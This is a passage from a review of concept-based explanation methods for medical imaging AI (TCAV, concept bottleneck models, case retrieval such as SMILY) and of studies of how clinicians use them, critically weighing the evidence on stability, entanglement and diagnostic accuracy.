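Kim and colleagues also checked TCAV against a known answer. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with captions, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions. A network that still did well must have relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores closely matched these results. When 50 crowd workers used heat maps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more to a network, they were right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They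 were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. But the workers never saw any TCAV scores, so the experiment doesn't show that people judge a model better with TCAV than with heat maps.

### What a class score can do for one patient

*Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey by Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026), distinguishes global explanations, which describe how a model behaves across a whole dataset, from local ones, which concern a single prediction. TCAV was designed to give global explanations. Kim and colleagues worried that local explanations of two images from the same class could contradict each other and reduce trust.

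If the TCAV score of irregular streaks for melanoma is 0.8, it is 0.8 for every patient whose lesion the model calls melanoma, including those whose moles are harmless. The score therefore can't help a dermatologist tell the model's correct melanoma predictions from its wrong ones.

A high score for rulers could still improve her calibration overall by giving her a reason to rely less on all of the model's melanoma diagnoses. But she would then also discount the correct ones, replacing some over-reliance with under-reliance.

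The directional derivatives differ between images, at least in most layers, so a developer could show the clinician the derivative for her own patient. In the toy case, the third melanoma has a derivative of −0.2, which means that stronger streaks would make the model less likely to diagnose melanoma. A clinician would want to know about such an odd result.

However, the derivative describes how the model's output would change if the concept became stronger, and the concept need not be in the image. A lesion without streaks can have a large positive derivative for streaks. To estimate whether the concept is present, a developer would have to measure how far the image's activations lie in the direction of the CAV. Kim and colleagues used this measure to sort pictures by concept, and some tools for searching past cases let users adjust it with a slider.

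The choice of layer can also make the derivative useless for a single patient. In many image networks, only an averaging step and a linear layer follow the last convolutional layer, so the gradient at that point is the same for every image. The derivative is then also the same for every image, and the TCAV score from a single CAV can only be 0 or 1.

Most importantly, the derivatives would have to differ when the model is wrong. Kim and colleagues report a small related experiment in their appendix. They altered random noise and other non-zebra pictures so that the network classified them as zebras with at least 99% confidence. The pattern of TCAV scores across concepts differed from the pattern for real zebras, and Kim and colleagues suggest that such a difference could serve as an alert.

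But these were deliberate attacks on the network. An ordinary diagnostic error, such as a harmless mole that looks like a melanoma, may well produce the usual pattern. A proper test would compare the derivatives for a model's right and wrong diagnoses and check whether they add any information beyond the model's confidence. The medical studies of TCAV below don't report such a test.

### Diabetic retinopathy and heart failure

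Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. The levels run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). At level 4, the signs doctors use had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant concept had a low one. At level 1, the scores partly differed from medical practice, because aneurysms that indicate a higher level also had a fairly high score. The network often graded level 1 patients as level 2, and the doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell it to give these aneurysms less weight at level 1.

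This is the most encouraging medical result for TCAV, since the concepts looked wrong where the model made mistakes. But the link between the scores and the mistakes is loose. A high score at level 1 means that more aneurysms raise the level 1 output, which on its own would pull patients towards level 1, yet the network mistakenly pushed them up to level 2. That could happen if aneurysms raise the level 2 output even more, but the published scores cover only levels 4 and 1. Doctors could also have learned to be careful with the network's level 2 grades from an ordinary count of its errors. TCAV offered a possible reason for the errors, which is more useful to someone who can fix the network than to someone deciding about a patient.

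Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, applied TCAV to AiTiALVSD, a commercial neural network that detects weak pumping of the heart's main chamber from an electrocardiogram (ECG). Several of the researchers work for the product's maker. In 681 patients, the model's AUROC was 0.919, which means it gave a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it about 92% of the time.

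Lee and colleagues tested nine ECG findings that cardiologists associate with heart failure, in each of the network's four blocks of layers. Left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical wiring, scored 0.984 in the first block. Right bundle branch block, atrial fibrillation and conduction disorders also averaged above 0.8. They conclude that the model is consistent with medical knowledge.

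The test was unlikely to reveal a mismatch between the model and medical knowledge, because all nine concepts were known risk factors and were compared with random features. Including a concept that should not matter, such as a recording artefact or the type of ECG machine, would have made the test harder. Several of the nine concepts also overlap, since bundle branch blocks are conduction disorders.

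The ECG model also shows that a TCAV score describes a class, not an individual patient. The model flagged 123 patients as having a weak heart. The reported sensitivity and predictive value imply that 88 of these warnings were right and 35 were wrong. The score of 0.984 for left bundle branch block applies equally to all 123 patients, including the 35 flagged wrongly.

Lee and colleagues also sorted the 123 flagged recordings into five groups by their activations in the first block. In one group of 16, about 81% of the warnings were right. In another group of 13, the average pumping function was slightly above the cut-off for the condition. Grouping patients by the model's internal activations might therefore help to estimate how reliable the model is for a particular patient, but these groups are far too small to establish that.

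### Scores that depend on the sample and the layer

Researchers have since found several reasons why the same network can produce different TCAV scores for the same concept. One is that the CAV depends on which random images the developer uses. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows mathematically that doubling the number of examples halves the variance of a CAV. But the variance of the TCAV score may not shrink at all, however many examples the developer collects. If the true derivative for some images is zero, a tiny error in the CAV decides whether they count as positive.

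Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, trace the instability to the same all-or-nothing count that moved the toy score from 0.8 to 0.6. They replace the count with a smooth function, so that a small change in a derivative changes the score only a little. One version gives a calibrated probability that the concept positively influences the output. This is useful for an auditor, but it doesn't measure how likely the diagnosis is to be right.

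The choice of layer is harder to fix. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, proved that CAVs from two layers can have the same effect on every image only if the computation between the layers has a special form, which is unlikely in a real network. They think CAVs from different layers represent different aspects of the concept. In one of their networks, a cross shape had a positive influence when measured at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although the classifiers recognised crosses with over 93% accuracy at both.

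The layers mostly agreed with each other. Nicolson and colleagues scored their agreement from 0 (an even split over whether a concept helps or hurts) to 1 (complete agreement). The average was 0.84 for computer-generated shapes and 0.87 for everyday photographs. But 23% of the scores for shapes and 14% of those for photographs were 0.5 or lower, where 0.5 is equivalent to a three-to-one split between four layers. A developer who tests only one layer can't tell whether the layers disagree this much about her concept.

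*E-TCAV* (2026) reports that a different way of computing the CAV makes scores more consistent across the last layers of a network. Developers would then see fewer contradictory results, though consistent scores can still be wrong.

### Concepts that occur together

A CAV trained on images of one concept can pick up another that tends to accompany it. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement and demonstrated it with a network that had to find striped triangles among coloured shapes. When all colours were equally common in all shapes, only stripes and triangles had high scores across several layers. When they changed the training images so that only triangles could be red, the score for red also became high, although colour was irrelevant to the task.

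The network found all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images, so Nicolson and colleagues think it probably didn't use the colour. This isn't conclusive, because red did indicate a triangle in those images, and a network could have used it as a clue without making mistakes.

Because TCAV counts only the signs of derivatives, even slight entanglement between concepts can produce an extreme score. Suppose a network ignores colour, and its derivative for triangles is 0.4 in every image. If the CAV for red has a cosine of 0.1 with the triangle direction, the derivative for red is 0.04 in every image. These derivatives are all positive, so the score for red is 1.

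Signs of disease often occur together. A melanoma with irregular streaks often has other irregular features, so a high score for streaks may be due to one of those instead. *ICON decomposition* (2026) still lists this problem among the main weaknesses of CAV-based scores.

A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears. If all the example images have stripes on the left, the CAV represents stripes on the left, and the score may not reflect stripes elsewhere. Nicolson and colleagues trained separate CAVs for each side, which showed whether a network is sensitive to location. A location-dependent CAV can be desirable in medicine, since some features, such as dark corners in skin images, always appear in the same place.

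### The melanoma test

Nicolson and colleagues then tried TCAV on a realistic medical task, recognising melanoma in a public collection of skin images. They trained a ResNet-50 network, which reached an AUROC of 0.91. They took the medical concepts, including regular and irregular streaks and blood vessels, from a second collection that experts had labelled. They also labelled three things that should not affect a diagnosis: dark corners, dark borders and rulers.

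With random skin images as the comparison set, the classifiers behind the medical CAVs were right 50% to 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when the comparison set was images in which experts had marked the concept as absent. Classifiers for the three irrelevant concepts, which are visually simpler, reached 80% to 90%.

Another flaw in the better classifiers was that the CAVs for regular and irregular blood vessels were often each other's closest match, although the two concepts are opposites and their CAVs should point in different directions. This probably happened because both CAVs had the same comparison images, which showed no vessels, so both partly represented the presence of vessels. A dermatologist reading the score for irregular vessels would therefore partly be reading a score for vessels of any kind.

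Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores, but this was not apparent from the scores themselves. Many were consistent across layers, and they looked much the same whichever comparison set the researchers used. Irregular features had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. Readers who saw only the scores could easily have taken them as proof that the network reasons like an expert.

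The result for rulers, the concept that a dermatologist would most like to check, was inconclusive. Rulers had a positive influence on melanoma diagnoses in one layer and a negative influence in another, and the two layers' classifiers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so there was no good reason to prefer either layer. There was weak evidence that the network was sensitive to dark corners.

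CAVs can still be useful. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, checking that the similarities between related concepts make sense, and mapping where in the image a CAV is sensitive. A developer can run these checks before releasing a model, but a clinician can't run them while seeing a patient. In his thesis *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, Nicolson (2024) argues that researchers should judge an explanation method by how useful it is to a specific kind of user. He presents his follow-up method, which creates concept vectors from text without labelled images, as a way for engineers to debug a chest X-ray model.

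### A missed shortcut in endoscopy

Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) compared TCAV with another concept-based method in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*. They applied both methods to the same network, a ResNet152 that sorts images from inside the digestive tract into normal and abnormal. It classified 95.3% of test images correctly. The researchers tested two concepts, polyps and medical instruments. Polyps are a reason to call an image abnormal, but instruments appear in both classes and should not affect the classification.

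As expected, polyps had a TCAV score of 1 for abnormal images and 0 for normal ones, and instruments had no significant influence. The five gastroenterologists in the study mostly found these scores plausible.

The second method, concept relevance propagation, traces a prediction backwards through the network and maps how much individual channels contributed to it. A channel is a set of units that respond to the same visual pattern in different parts of an image. In these maps, instruments counted towards "normal". Instruments aren't a sign of health, so the network appeared to have learned a shortcut from its training images.

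Storås and colleagues settled the disagreement by cutting insertion tubes out of some images and pasting them into images without instruments. Accuracy fell from 94.3% to 78.3% on abnormal images and rose from 94.9% to 96.7% on normal ones. The network was therefore more likely to classify images as normal, which in practice would mean missed disease. A pasted tube may hide part of a polyp or leave unnatural edges, which could explain some of the drop, but the direction of the change fits the relevance maps.

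The researchers suggest that TCAV's linear classifier may have found an incomplete or skewed direction for the concept. A simpler reason may be that a single CAV for all instruments combines objects with opposite effects, which could cancel out. Insertion tubes pushed the network towards "normal", but the relevance maps linked instruments marked with the number 20 to "abnormal".

They also measured TCAV at the last convolutional layer, where each CAV's score in a standard ResNet can only be 0 or 1, so the perfect scores for polyps are less impressive than they look. An insignificant result for instruments would mean that some CAVs pointed towards "normal" and others towards "abnormal".

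Relevance propagation isn't a general replacement, because it works only if individual channels represent the concept. The convincing evidence of the shortcut came from changing the images and observing that the diagnosis changed. This test requires no theory about the network's internal layers, and a clinician can understand the result without knowing what a CAV is.

### Concept bottleneck models

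Some of these difficulties arise because TCAV looks for concepts in a network that was not required to use them. A concept bottleneck model instead predicts the probability that each concept is present in the image, then derives the diagnosis from those probabilities alone. The probabilities are specific to each patient. If the model predicts "scale" on a lesion that has none, the clinician can set that probability to 0 and see whether the diagnosis changes.

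Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020 and found that the models became more accurate when a program replaced wrong concept values with the correct ones. In practice, the benefit depends on whether people notice the wrong values and avoid introducing new errors.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested this at Cardiff University with 12 dermatology clinicians. Each judged ten images of either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A DenseNet-121 model displayed its diagnosis and 22 concepts, which the clinicians could adjust with sliders. The model was right on 88.5% of its full test set but only seven of the ten study images.

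Seven of the 12 clinicians used the sliders, making 93 changes. About half of these were corrections, and the rest looked like experiments to see how the model would react. The concept values mostly became more accurate, but the model's diagnoses didn't. Only 14 of the changes altered the diagnosis. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weights the concepts differently than people do, so a clinician can correct a feature she considers important without affecting the diagnosis.

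Clinicians who used the sliders were also about as accurate (right in 78.6% of cases) as those who didn't (78.0%). With 12 participants, the study could have missed even a substantial benefit. The clinicians did better than the model's 70%, but this doesn't show that the two complemented each other, because the study had no condition without AI and the clinicians might have done just as well alone.

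Furby and colleagues see a benefit for trust calibration. In cases where clinicians changed a concept, they agreed with the model's original diagnosis 65.6% of the time, close to its accuracy of 70%. In the other cases they agreed 81.8% of the time, which the researchers interpret as over-trust. But clinicians are more likely to use the sliders when they already doubt the diagnosis, so the doubt may have caused the changes rather than resulted from them. An agreement rate near 70% also doesn't show that clinicians agreed in the cases where the model was correct.

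A larger experiment with 104 lay people used the card game blackjack, with one model that recommended the best move 98.9% of the time and another that did so 81.3% of the time. Just showing players the concepts, such as the total value of their cards, raised their accuracy from 84.6% to 91.0% with the better model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the weaker one. The combined difference across both models was just significant in a one-sided test. Players who saw the concepts also agreed with the model more often, which is enough to raise accuracy when the model is nearly always right. With the better model, their accuracy was still well below the 98.9% they would have reached by always following its recommendations.

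Being able to change concepts brought no significant further gain. Changes maintained or improved the weaker model's accuracy, as Koh and colleagues' simulation would predict, but tended to make the better model's recommendations worse.

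## How specialists use concept tools and case retrieval

Technical tests can show whether a concept score is stable or misleading, but not how specialists use it. Researchers have studied this by watching small groups of specialists work with concept tools and asking for their opinions. Most of these studies have no more than a dozen participants, which is enough to learn how people use a tool, what confuses them and what they would prefer, but far too few to tell whether the tool makes their diagnoses more accurate. In some of the studies, the researchers never asked for a diagnosis.

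### How case retrieval works

A pathologist who is unsure about a tissue sample often looks for similar images in textbooks or online. Case retrieval automates this search. A neural network converts every image in an archive into an embedding, a list of numbers that places the image at a point in a space with many dimensions. Images with similar visual features lie close together in this space. When the pathologist submits a new image, the system computes its embedding, finds the nearest neighbours in the archive and shows them with their known diagnoses.

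Google's SMILY (Similar Medical Images Like Yours) is a prototype of this kind. Its network learned from photographs of people, animals and objects, not tissue. *Similar image search for histopathology* (Hegde, Hipp and colleagues, 2019) compared its results with pathologists' labels. In 62.0% of searches for prostate tissue, at least one of the first five results showed the same kind of structure, such as an artery or a nerve, compared with 28.3% for random results. In 73.1%, at least one had the same Gleason pattern, which indicates how aggressive a prostate cancer is.

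In about a quarter of searches, none of the first five results had the right pattern. A pathologist who adopted the most common diagnosis among the results would be wrong in all of these cases and in some of the others, because four wrong results can outnumber a right one.

Two images can also be similar because they come from the same organ, have the same stain or show the same grade of cancer, and the pathologist may care about only one of these. A plain search doesn't let her specify which.

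### Tools for refining a search

Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, spent several months with three pathologists to learn what they wanted from SMILY. The pathologists wanted to control which features counted, and their priorities changed even within a case. They also wanted to see the most similar images from other diagnoses, as a check on what else the tissue could be. The researchers built three refinement tools:

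- With refine-by-region, the pathologist crops the image to one part, such as a single gland, and SMILY searches with the crop alone.
- With refine-by-example, she marks useful results, and SMILY averages their embeddings and searches from that point.
- With refine-by-concept, she moves a slider to get results with more or less of a concept such as "fused glands".

The sliders use CAVs, which the researchers trained with a linear classifier, as in TCAV. If q is the embedding of the pathologist's image and V_c is the CAV for fused glands, setting the slider to +0.5 produces a new query:

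q' = q + 0.5 · V_c

SMILY then shows the nearest neighbours of q' instead of those of q. Its embeddings have 128 dimensions, but this example uses two. If q is (2, 1) and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), q' is (2.3, 1.4). The archive contains a grade 3 cancer at (2, 0.8) and a grade 4 cancer at (2.5, 1.6). The grade 3 case is closer to q (a distance of 0.20, compared with 0.78), but the grade 4 case is closer to q' (0.28, compared with 0.67), so it now comes first.

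The slider shows what diagnoses similar patients with more fused glands received; it doesn't change anything about the current patient. This comparison is useful if the pathologist can judge for herself how fused the glands in her image are.

A new slider needs few labelled images. Two pathologists labelled 100 images, and CAVs trained on 20 labels had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with CAVs trained on all of them. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and two random directions in 128 dimensions usually have a similarity close to 0. More labels would therefore hardly change the direction, but this doesn't show that the direction represents the right concept.

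Cai and colleagues therefore also tested the sliders' results, using four concepts and 40 images. Two pathologists rated how strongly the results showed the concept, without knowing which results came from a slider. The average on a seven-point scale was 5.4 with the slider and 2.6 without it. Refine-by-example was less effective on the same images, where the averages were 4.6 with it and 2.8 without it.

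Some sliders still picked up other concepts. When a third pathologist tried to guess the concepts from the results alone, he or she named three additional features for the fused-glands slider, two of which tend to occur with fused glands. At its maximum setting, this slider sometimes returned harmless connective tissue with small dots that look like heavily fused glands. The same entanglement distorts TCAV scores, but pathologists can see and ignore an irrelevant image, while they can't detect the problem from a TCAV score alone.

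### Twelve pathologists and six contested images

Twelve pathologists then assessed six prostate images on which other pathologists had disagreed. Each used SMILY with its refinement tools for three images and a conventional interface, which simply listed the most similar cases, for the other three. They gave these average ratings on seven-point scales:

| Rating | SMILY with refinement tools | Conventional list |
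|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the cases for diagnosis | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Effort | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Help in thinking through the diagnosis | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Perceived capability of the system | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Perceived benevolence of the system | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Willingness to keep using it | 5.6 | 2.7 |

All these differences were statistically significant, and all 12 pathologists preferred SMILY. But the interface had no significant effect on their accuracy (p = 0.55) or their confidence (p = 0.7).

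The study could have missed even a large effect on accuracy, because the pathologists made only 36 diagnoses with each interface. If they were right about half the time, a difference would have to exceed roughly 23 percentage points to be significant, even if every diagnosis were independent. Contested images also make accuracy harder to measure, since experts disagree about the right answer. Cai and colleagues say detecting subtle differences would take a full clinical trial.

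The study also compared two ways of searching, so it can't show whether case retrieval is better than no retrieval. Trust rose, as measured by ratings of capability and benevolence, which are parts of a standard trust questionnaire. The refinement tools found more relevant images, but there was no evidence that they improved diagnoses.

SMILY steers a search with the same kind of vector that TCAV uses. It doesn't show TCAV scores or give the pathologist a diagnosis to accept or reject, so it doesn't test TCAV as an explanation of AI advice. Its popularity is therefore little evidence of whether a concept score would help a doctor decide when to follow a model.

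### What the pathologists did with the tools

The pathologists clicked through several pages of results with the conventional list, but with SMILY they mostly stayed on the first page and refined the search. They often began by cropping the image and then made finer adjustments with examples or sliders. Each slider adjustment took a median of 15 seconds, compared with 86 seconds for each round of choosing examples.

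Specialists also used the tools to test their own hypotheses. The extent of gland fusion helps to separate grade 3 from grade 4 prostate cancer, so some moved the fused-glands slider back and forth to see where their case fell between past cases of both grades. Others checked whether more and more of the results had the diagnosis they expected, and felt reassured if they did.

This reassurance can be circular. When a pathologist marks examples, SMILY searches from their average embedding instead of the embedding of the patient's image. If she suspects grade 3 and marks two grade 3 images, the next results will probably include more grade 3 cases. The patient's image affects those results only through her choice of examples, so they are hardly independent evidence. One pathologist worried about putting too much of their own interpretation into the search through the sliders.

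Cai and colleagues warn of confirmation bias for similar reasons. They saw no sign that SMILY made decisions worse, though their sample was big enough to detect only a very large effect. They suggest that a system could show users searches they haven't tried, or alert them when a refinement has strengthened the evidence for a diagnosis they aren't considering.

The pathologists also used the tools to investigate the algorithm, a use the researchers had not designed them for. One pathologist kept getting images of prostatic intraepithelial neoplasia, abnormal cells that can precede cancer, and wondered whether the algorithm was wrong or had picked up something real. To answer such questions, pathologists cropped out the part of the image they suspected of causing the strange results and searched again. If the results changed, the suspected part was responsible, and the pathologist could judge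 whether it mattered medically.

This comes close to the trust calibration clinicians need, because the pathologists try to find out in a single case whether they or the algorithm made a mistake. A static explanation doesn't let them run such a test. The study describes how pathologists tried to separate the algorithm's errors from their own, but it doesn't report how often they succeeded.

### Case retrieval since SMILY

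Few clinicians have been able to try anything similar in practice. Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the gap*, report that no commercial case retrieval system exists for clinical radiology and that no such tool is widely used for diagnosis in pathology. One obstacle is a lack of archives with confirmed diagnoses, since a very similar case can mislead if its diagnosis is unconfirmed. They also know of no system that lets clinicians choose which kind of similarity to search by, although SMILY's sliders offered a version of this for prostate tissue in 2019.

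*Web engine for tumor pathology image retrievals on massive scales* also evaluated search quality, in a blinded test where three pathologists searched a newer engine with 101 tumour images. In *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions*, radiologists used retrieval on MRI scans of the eye socket. But that study measured diagnoses and belongs with the randomised comparisons.

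### What gastroenterologists thought of concept explanations

The five gastroenterologists in Storås and colleagues' study answered a questionnaire about the explanations of the endoscopy network. All were highly experienced and had some knowledge of machine learning.

Three of the specialists had a positive impression of the TCAV scores and two had a negative one. One thought the scores were useful for checking whether the model used the right patterns, while another thought they contained too little information. Opinions of the concept relevance maps were slightly worse, with two positive and three negative, mainly because the maps seemed too complex to use during a procedure.

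Yet the relevance maps had revealed the network's instrument shortcut, which the TCAV scores had missed. A difference of one opinion among five doctors means little, but the result shows why doctors' approval is a poor guide to whether an explanation exposes a model's faults. Doctors will find a score convincing if it confirms what they expect, even if it omits the model's worst fault.

The doctors also disagreed about how to use an explanation. One liked heat maps because they show whether the model and the doctor focus on the same area. Another pointed out that a model may not interpret images as doctors do. It could reach a correct answer for reasons that look odd to a doctor, who would then trust that answer less than she should. So checking an explanation against one's own reasoning can prevent over-reliance, but it can also cause under-reliance.

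Their preferences varied so much that no single display would have satisfied all five. One wanted Grad-CAM heat maps, one wanted several methods together, and one wanted no explanations at all during procedures. Storås and colleagues conclude that the explanations aren't ready for clinical use but can help developers. In *Beyond Explanation* (2026), for example, adjusting the weights of misleading concepts corrected a model's errors on ultrasound images of ovarian masses.

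### Explanations that made wrong predictions more convincing

The Proto-Caps model estimates how likely a lung nodule on a CT scan is to be malignant and scores attributes that radiologists use, such as how round the nodule is and whether it has spikes. *Interpretable Medical Image Classification using Prototype Learning and Privileged Information* (2023) describes how the model adds a prototype, a typical example from the training images, for each attribute. The display combines concept scores with something like case retrieval, but each example illustrates one attribute instead of a whole case.

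In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) asked six radiologists to assess 36 nodules with this model's help. For 12 nodules, the radiologists saw only the malignancy score. For another 12, they also saw the attribute scores, and for the last 12, they saw the prototypes as well. The researchers chose the nodules so that the model was wrong on half of them, although its reported accuracy is 93%.

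The radiologists did best with the full explanation when the model was right. When it was wrong, they did worse with the full explanation than with none, while attribute scores alone made little difference. They also rated their confidence in the model's output, as distinct from their own diagnosis. This confidence was fairly high for correct predictions with or without explanations, but for wrong predictions it tended to rise as the explanation became more detailed.

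This is weak evidence because Gallée and colleagues report no significance tests and each version of the display covered only six wrong predictions. Differences between the nodules could also explain part of the result. The radiologists saw flat images without the patient's history, which may have made them less confident and easier to persuade.

Making the model wrong half the time also exaggerates the harm relative to normal use. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by 5 points when the model is right and lowers it by 15 points when the model is wrong. The average effect would be a loss of 5 points in this study, but a gain of 3.6 points with a model that is right 93% of the time.

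Five of the six radiologists said the attribute scores helped them judge malignancy, and three said the same of the prototypes. Such answers are common in this field. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) includes a questionnaire item on whether explanations would help the user diagnose more accurately. This item measures perceived performance, which can rise while actual performance falls.

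Better prototypes may not solve the problem. *FunnyNodules* (2025) tested Proto-Caps on artificial nodules with known attributes and found that the model's prototypes mostly matched those attributes. But a model can describe a nodule's shape correctly and still be wrong about whether it is cancer, and the accurate description may make the wrong diagnosis more persuasive.

Explaining a model's uncertainty may work better than explaining its diagnosis. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts assessed a model's classifications of blood cells. When they saw only an uncertainty score, they agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. After they also saw an explanation of the uncertainty, their confidence mostly rose for right predictions and fell for wrong ones. This evidence is limited because only five people took part, they reported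 their own changes in confidence, and they assessed cell images rather than patients.

### Evidence for and against each diagnosis

Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes a different response to over-reliance, called evaluative AI. Instead of recommending a diagnosis, the system gives evidence for and against each diagnosis the clinician chooses to consider. In Miller's skin cancer example, a lesion's colour and occasional bleeding support basal cell carcinoma, while its asymmetric shape counts against it. Similar past cases could serve as further evidence.

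Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Evaluative AI*, turned the idea into a working tool. A user uploads a skin image and selects one of seven diagnoses, and the tool shows how strongly each concept supports or contradicts it. It measures this by the weight of evidence:

weight = ln [P(concept | diagnosis) / P(concept | other diagnoses)]

Suppose irregular streaks appear in 40% of melanomas and 10% of other lesions. Their weight for melanoma is ln 4, or about 1.39. If regular pigmentation appears in 20% of melanomas and 50% of other lesions, its weight is ln 0.4, or about −0.92. A lesion with both features has a total weight of 0.47, which multiplies the odds of melanoma by 1.6. If the base rate is 10%, the probability rises to about 15%.

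Like the log-odds rule, this sum counts overlapping evidence twice, for example if irregular streaks and irregular dots usually occur together.

The concepts must also be correct. The version with named concepts uses CAVs for features such as streaks and pigmentation, each trained on 50 images with the feature and 50 without. Similar CAVs proved unreliable in Nicolson and colleagues' melanoma test. The tool could therefore show a clinician convincing evidence of melanoma based on streaks that aren't there. She might notice this mistake more easily than a wrong probability, since she can look for the streaks herself. The other version finds features without labels and numbers them ("Feature 1", "Feature 2"), so the user has to work out from example images what each one means.

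Le and colleagues tested the tool's classifications on 140 images and found them about as good as those of the networks it was built on. They did not collect skin specialists' opinions, which they left to future work. A later prototype in *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) also lets clinicians remove evidence they disagree with or move it to the other side.

Clinicians may not welcome a choice of several answers. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) analysed written comments from 158 participants in an experiment with physicians. Six complained of confusion or discomfort when the AI suggested divergent treatments, and five of them had received a list of options to consider. Seven wrote that the AI made them think harder about the case, but five of them had received a single recommendation,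 the format that Miller wants to replace. The comments don't support the idea that several options make doctors think more, though they are very few, and a list of treatments isn't the same as evidence about a diagnosis.

Other new concept tools have had similarly little testing with clinicians. In *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026), one radiologist rated a breast imaging model's reasoning on 20 cases. For *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (2025), three dermatologists each reviewed reports on five lesions. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) calls formal evaluation by radiologists an important next step. Such expert reviews can catch explanations that make no medical sense, but they don't show how a clinician would respond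 to a sensible explanation of a wrong diagnosis.

### Observation in the clinic

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) is an 18-month study of a Norwegian hospital team testing a model that predicts cerebral palsy from three-minute videos of infants. One researcher spent 73 hours with three clinicians. The team tested the model on nine infants and revealed its predictions only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment.

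When the developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they needed, the clinicians couldn't say. They became more specific when the model disagreed with them. It gave the second infant a 1% risk, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and one asked to see what in the video had led to the prediction. The developers then added a graph of the predicted risk for every five-second stretch so that the clinicians could rewatch the suspicious parts. For the third infant, the clinicians replayed the last 30 seconds and noticed a clenched fist, which they considered a coincidence because there were no other signs.

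The graph shows when the model's estimate is high but not why, so it is more like a heat map over time than a concept explanation. The clinicians supplied the concepts themselves. Sporsem and colleagues interpret this as evaluative AI in practice, though the system still gave a prediction.

The clearest disagreement was over the eighth infant, for whom the model estimated a 76% risk of cerebral palsy while the clinicians thought the risk was low. They watched the video again and did an additional assessment of the infant's movements, which did not go very well. They still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to monitor the child more closely. This seems sensible, since they neither dismissed the warning nor gave up their own judgment. But clinicians can usually diagnose cerebral palsy with confidence only between the ages of one and two, so the case doesn't show whether the model's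 warning was right.

Some clinicians may check the model less carefully. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested a tool that predicts patients' risks in nephrology and obstetrics. Screen recordings of 12 clinicians showed that the nine seniors inspected the underlying data much more than the three juniors. Among the eight clinicians with accuracy results, the five seniors' accuracy rose from 56% without the tool to 80% with it, while the three juniors' fell from 73% to 60%. Neither change was statistically significant. If each person judged five cases in each condition, which would fit the percentages, the juniors' decline amounts to two answers.

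## Reader studies that add explanations to AI advice step by step

Stepwise reader studies try to measure separately how an AI's diagnosis and its explanation affect clinicians' accuracy, because observation can't distinguish the two effects. The same clinicians, called readers, judge a set of cases first without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, then with the diagnosis and an explanation. Researchers attribute the change in accuracy between the first and second rounds to the diagnosis, and the change between the second and third to the explanation.

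Each reader is compared with herself, so differences in skill between readers largely cancel out and a study can detect a fairly small effect without hundreds of participants. The middle round, in which readers see the AI's advice without an explanation, is also useful because comparing only unaided diagnosis with explained advice wouldn't show whether the explanation contributed anything.

### The problem with a fixed order

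The explanation always comes last, so its apparent effect includes everything else that changes between rounds. Readers get used to the task, the software and the type of image, or they get tired and rush. If they remember a case, they may repeat their earlier answer. In the third round, they also see the same advice on the same case for the second time. A dermatologist who rejected the diagnosis "melanoma" in the second round might accept it in the third, with or without an explanation.

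When readers get plain advice first and explanations later, practice can make the explanations seem helpful. If practice adds one percentage point of accuracy per round and explanations add nothing, readers who score 72% with plain advice will score 73% with explanations. Boredom can hide a real benefit by lowering accuracy in later rounds. To rule out these effects, researchers could have half of the readers repeat the plain-advice round instead of moving on to explanations, or assign explanations at random, as other experiments have done. None of the studies below used either method.

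### Criteria and regions for melanoma

The largest of these studies is *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024). Its model, built on ResNet-50, looks for criteria that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a lesion. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma criteria, and otherwise a nevus, or harmless mole. Its explanations therefore concern the lesion on the screen, unlike a TCAV score.

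The readers saw the names of the criteria, an outline around the regions that had most influenced the model, and a note on whether the evidence for each criterion was strong. Two dermatologists who advised the team had found that coloured heat maps hid the lesion, so the team used plain outlines. The study tested these elements together, so it can't show which of them had an effect.

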